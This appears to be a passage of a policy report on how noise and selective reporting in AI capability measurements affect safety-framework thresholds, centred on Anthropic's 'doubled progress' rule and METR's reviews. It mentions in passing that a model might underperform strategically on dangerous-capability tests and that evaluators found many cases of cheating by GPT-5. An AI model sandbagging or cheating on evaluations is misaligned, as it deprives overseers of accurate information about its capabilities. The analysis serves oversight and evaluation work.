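The ECI and METR's series both sped up by similar amounts in 2024. If developers had suddenly become much more selective about which results they reported, only the ECI should have sped up. The estimates are too rough to rule out a small effect, but selective reporting is unlikely to explain most of the speed-up.

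Rapid progress is therefore a secure conclusion for the kinds of task that both series cover. Since 2024, horizons on these tasks have doubled about every three to five months in both series and in the main reanalysis. Kwa (2026), in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, notes that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, or a doubling every three and a half months. But he also thinks that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. The length of task that a given model can do is much less certain, and estimates of it could easily be off by a factor of two.

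Both series rely heavily on tasks with answers that a computer can check, so neither shows that progress is equally fast on other tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons converted from the ECI with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. At a four-month doubling time, a factor of 33 equals 20 months of progress. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, which would mean that the trend overstates the rate of progress on this work as well as the level.

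The comparison is weaker because the converted horizons are extrapolations, not METR's measurements, and because real work includes some tasks that nobody could complete as described, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the curve METR fitted to Opus 4.6, this alone would make the model's 80% horizon ten times shorter. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the gap in level, but they would not obviously explain slower growth.

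### Whether progress has sped up again

Claims of a recent acceleration depend more on modelling choices. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test in which models have no external tools. Companies have trained models heavily on work that a computer can check, so the speed-up may apply to a narrower range of tasks than the main finding implies. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a real change there.

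The latest claim concerns only Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal evidence, including scores on the company's own capability index, the AECI. METR estimated that progress on this index had become 1.9 times as fast but was uncertain about the cause, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

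The AECI chart includes models that Anthropic had not released, so it avoids one bias of public series. But outsiders can check little of the analysis, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The size of the acceleration also depends on how one fits the trend line. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the chart for different groups of models, such as public models only or each period's largest model. METR had rejected the idea that a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, could explain the whole change. dprkay found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also matched the points well.

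The two readings lead to different forecasts, because a one-off jump brings every later date forward by the same amount. A threshold that is 24 months away at the old pace would be about 13 months away at 1.9 times that pace, and about 15 at 1.63 times. Scores from a few more models should help distinguish the two readings, if Anthropic publishes them.

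## What the errors mean for tracking dangerous capabilities

Companies now use estimates like METR's for Anthropic to help decide when to take safety precautions. The leading developers have each published a safety framework, a policy that lists thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what the company will do when its models reach them. A slope error of a few percent makes little difference to most forecasts, but when a measurement is close to one of these thresholds, the error can lead to a missed warning or a false alarm.

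### Thresholds on a level and on a rate

Most thresholds are defined by a model's ability to do something dangerous. An AI system reaches one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development.

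Companies seldom express these thresholds as test scores. An early exception was Anthropic's limit on Claude 3's ability to replicate and adapt on its own. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* quotes the rule: a model reached the limit if it passed at least half of a set of tasks, and one success in ten attempts counted as a pass. Anthropic now writes that it cannot say in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

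Companies also define similar dangers differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how they word their thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI's High level depends on what a model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much extra harm to expect, so the same model could reach one company's threshold but not the other's.

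A rate threshold concerns how fast models are improving. Anthropic has one for the automation of AI research, which it considers met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The acceleration has to meet three conditions:

1. Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in aggregate AI capabilities. It compares this rate with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help. "Extended" means at least three generations of models.
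2. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
3. Continuing the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

Doubled progress means two years' worth of normal progress in one year. If normal progress multiplies effective computing power by 9 each year, doubled progress multiplies it by about 81. On an index where steady progress forms a straight line, such as the ECI, doubled progress adds twice as many points a year.

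In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that the rule refers to capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress also depends on computing power, so doubling progress might take a four- to ninefold speed-up in researchers' work, and more once the easiest ideas run out. Staff feeling twice as productive is therefore not evidence that progress has doubled.

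OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement also includes a rate threshold of a fivefold speed-up in producing a new generation of models, sustained for several months. The post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has not defined "generational improvement" or said how many months "several" means.

### A doubling rule with biased measurements

A constant level error has no effect on a rate threshold, but a slope error can make it trigger too late or too early. Suppose that true progress is 10 index points a year and growing selection adds 2, so the company records a baseline of 12. Its doubling rule then requires a measured rate of 24. If true progress doubles to 20 and selection still adds 2, the measured rate is only 22 and the rule doesn't trigger. True progress would have to reach 22 points a year, or 2.2 times its baseline, to trigger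 it.

In general, if true baseline progress is g, and selection adds e₀ to the slope in the baseline period and e₁ afterwards, the rule triggers when real progress reaches this multiple of g:

multiple = 2 + (2e₀ − e₁)/g

With g at 10 points a year, some examples are:

| Slope error in baseline period (e₀) | Slope error afterwards (e₁) | Multiple that triggers the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
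| +2 | +2 | 2.2 |
| +2 | +4 | 2.0 |
| +2 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 0 | +3 | 1.7 |
| −2 | −2 | 1.8 |

In the third row, selection inflates both slopes by 20%, so their ratio is correct. The case in the fourth row could happen if selection stopped growing because outside testers took over from the company.

The fifth row shows a false alarm. The company measured its baseline correctly but later tried more variants each year, or gave each new model more computing time on the tests, so real progress of 17 points a year was measured as 20. If real progress had not accelerated, selection would have to add 10 points a year to trigger the rule, which is far more than lucky scores among hidden variants could plausibly add. False alarms are therefore likely only when real progress has sped up considerably.

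Errors in the measured pace of progress may delay an alarm only slightly. Suppose the real pace rises steadily from the baseline to twice the baseline over a year, then keeps rising at the same rate. An alarm that should trigger at twice the baseline but triggers at 2.2 times would be about two and a half months late. The ordinary delay in measuring a trend is longer, because a line fitted to the past year's models shows roughly the pace of six months ago.

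Anthropic's choice of baseline can also cause a winner's curse. Suppose Anthropic compares current progress with whichever of five past periods appears fastest, when each had a true pace of 10 points a year, measured with a standard error of 1. By the best-of-k formula, the chosen period's pace will appear to be about 11.2, so the rule will require a reading of 22.3 instead of 20. The effect is smaller if one period really was faster than the others.

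### Anthropic's measurements near the threshold

The measured acceleration has been very close to a factor of two. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put it at "less than a factor of 2" (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The private version gave a central estimate just below two and noted that the true figure could plausibly be higher (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of its leading indicators (early signs of faster progress) implied a factor of 1.97.

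If a reading of 1.97 came from a benchmark index, a slope error equal to 3% of the true baseline pace in both periods would be enough to hide a real doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

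The later estimate from Anthropic's capability index was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty varies gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic had also progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which may have made the later acceleration look larger than it was. These choices of method affect the estimate much more than a few percent of selection bias does.

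On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In its document on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company said it did not think that model met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. Acting on a forecast avoids waiting for a trend, but outsiders can't check this one because Anthropic withheld its forecasts for future models.

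### When a low score benefits the developer

Developers usually want high scores, but a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities can lead to expensive safeguards or a delayed release. In a 2024 discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one participant noted that a chief executive has a strong incentive to release models because holding one back could endanger the company. Another replied that the chief executive would only approve or reject a report arguing that the model was below the threshold. That decision could still be influenced by the same incentive.

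Picking the lowest of several scores understates capability by as much as picking the highest overstates it. Suppose the limit is 50% on a test with 100 tasks and a model's true score is 52%. If testers score three equally capable versions whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the lowest score will average about 49%, just under the limit.

Making too few attempts has a similar effect. Under the old Claude 3 rule, a model with exactly a 10% chance of success on a task would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time. With only three attempts, it would fail them all 73% of the time.

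The known problems with published safety evaluations fit this pattern, though none proves that a company deliberately sought a low score. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It thought there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models, and it began tracking these gaps.

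In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of its models automating research with catastrophic results was very low. METR's outside assessment, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. METR also thought that the public report in August understated the acceleration described in the private one. This is selective reporting in the direction one would expect from the company's incentives, but the difference between the reported figures, "less than 2" and 1.97, is tiny.

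These reviews cover only a few reports from one company, so they cannot show how often developers omit results. OpenAI has had less outside scrutiny in this area. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that self-improvement was the only danger category in the GPT-5.5 report for which OpenAI used no external evaluators.

A model might also score low on purpose, and extra runs would not reveal this if it did so every time. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped the evaluators conclude that the model was probably not underperforming strategically. The review also revealed many cases of cheating.

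Companies can also have reasons to report high scores. They sell AI for finding security flaws, so a high cyber score can attract customers, and admitting a danger can earn a company trust. Anthropic declared that its research threshold had been met before it could point to a current model that met it. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, after rating earlier models as only High. Analysts should therefore not assume that every safety score is too low.

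### Disclosure rules

The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024 commit companies to setting out the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Anterola and colleagues report that all the frontier companies have adopted the commitments, and that laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly require safety frameworks. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act concern catastrophic risks, which include contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

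SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. A summary can be accurate and still leave out the highest-scoring run. Anterola and colleagues complain that companies often use private internal tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic publishes risk reports with some redactions and aims to have independent experts review them. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to publish its findings with each frontier release. A group of OpenAI leaders reviews the reports on capabilities and safeguards, then advises management on whether to release the model.

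Voluntary reporting standards are more detailed. Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and derived a framework that includes registering the design in advance, recording pilot runs and logging changes during testing. Their published cards leave most of these process details to separate registration systems, because more forms would discourage evaluators from taking part. Even so, the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that the cards ask for.

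### Three remedies and their costs

A developer could register its evaluation plan before testing. For a level threshold, the plan would name the tests, model versions, tools and computing budget, and state which result would count as reaching the threshold. For a rate threshold, it could follow Anterola and colleagues' proposal to measure progress, establish a baseline trend and check whether a new model breaks it. Fixing the baseline period and fitting method in advance matters most, because an analyst free to choose among estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 could justify saying either that the model breaks the trend or that it doesn't.

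The main drawback of registering a test plan in advance is inflexibility. A plan written six months earlier might use a saturated test or omit a new elicitation technique, which would make the result too low. Anthropic's 2024 review describes a case in which the company replaced the autonomy tasks named in its policy with ones it considered better. A registered plan should allow such changes if the company records them and, where possible, still reports results on the original test. To protect secrets, the company could give the plan to an outside auditor and publish only a dated fingerprint of the file.

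Developers could also report every attempt, including failed runs and versions they did not release. This would take little work, since software can keep the log automatically, but an auditor would have to confirm that no runs are missing. The log would show readers whether a low score came from a weak model or from too few tries. For some dangers, the best result is the most relevant one because an attacker can keep trying. Publishing it alongside the average would give a cautious estimate that might provide a small safety margin.

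Outside testers could rerun the evaluations on private questions, so that the developer would no longer control the questions or the choice of results. This is the most convincing remedy, but it also takes the most resources. METR says its limited capacity can delay measurements or make it skip models, and safety evaluators may need permission to handle dangerous information about weapons.

METR's study of Anthropic's research ran from August 12 to October 29, according to Brinsa, and METR did not test the unreleased models itself. If progress was twice as fast as before, those eleven weeks saw roughly five months of progress at the old pace. An outside review can therefore be out of date when it appears, unless the evaluators work inside the company throughout development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would include such embedded evaluators, auditing,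 and speed limits.

Outside reviews can have publication bias too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any of it. It did neither, and they did not change their conclusions. But if companies can veto reviews, the published ones could be more favourable than the rest. A public register of every review started would at least show which ones were never published.

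Another approach is to use a measure that leaves less room for choosing among benchmarks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits that partly use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, so a developer could stay within a loss limit while its models became much better at dangerous tasks.

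### False alarms and missed warnings

A company cannot avoid both kinds of error when its measurements are this rough. If a false alarm costs F and a missed warning costs M, it should act when the probability that it has reached the threshold exceeds

F / (F + M)

If missing a warning is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, acting is justified once the probability of a doubling reaches 10%. Waiting for a central estimate of a doubling means waiting until that probability is about 50%, which makes sense only if the two errors are equally harmful.

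If the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around METR's estimate is the usual 95% interval, a doubling had a probability of roughly 40%. On those numbers, a company should act if it considers a missed warning more than one and a half times as costly as a false alarm. The next table shows what happens if it acts at a lower reading, assuming the same amount of noise and no bias:

| Reading that triggers action | Chance of missing a true doubling | Chance of a false alarm if progress is 1.5 times as fast |
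|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 50% | 4% |
| 1.8 | 25% | 13% |
| 1.6 | 8% | 34% |

If progress had not really accelerated, a single reading of 1.6 or more would be very unlikely. Checking repeatedly would raise the risk of a false alarm, and so would letting an analyst choose where the trend changed.

The right trigger also depends on the response. Extra logging, a second round of tests and a call to outside evaluators take little enough effort to justify acting at 1.6, while a long pause in development needs stronger evidence. Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding precautions. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company also plans a separate policy on the pace of development by that date.
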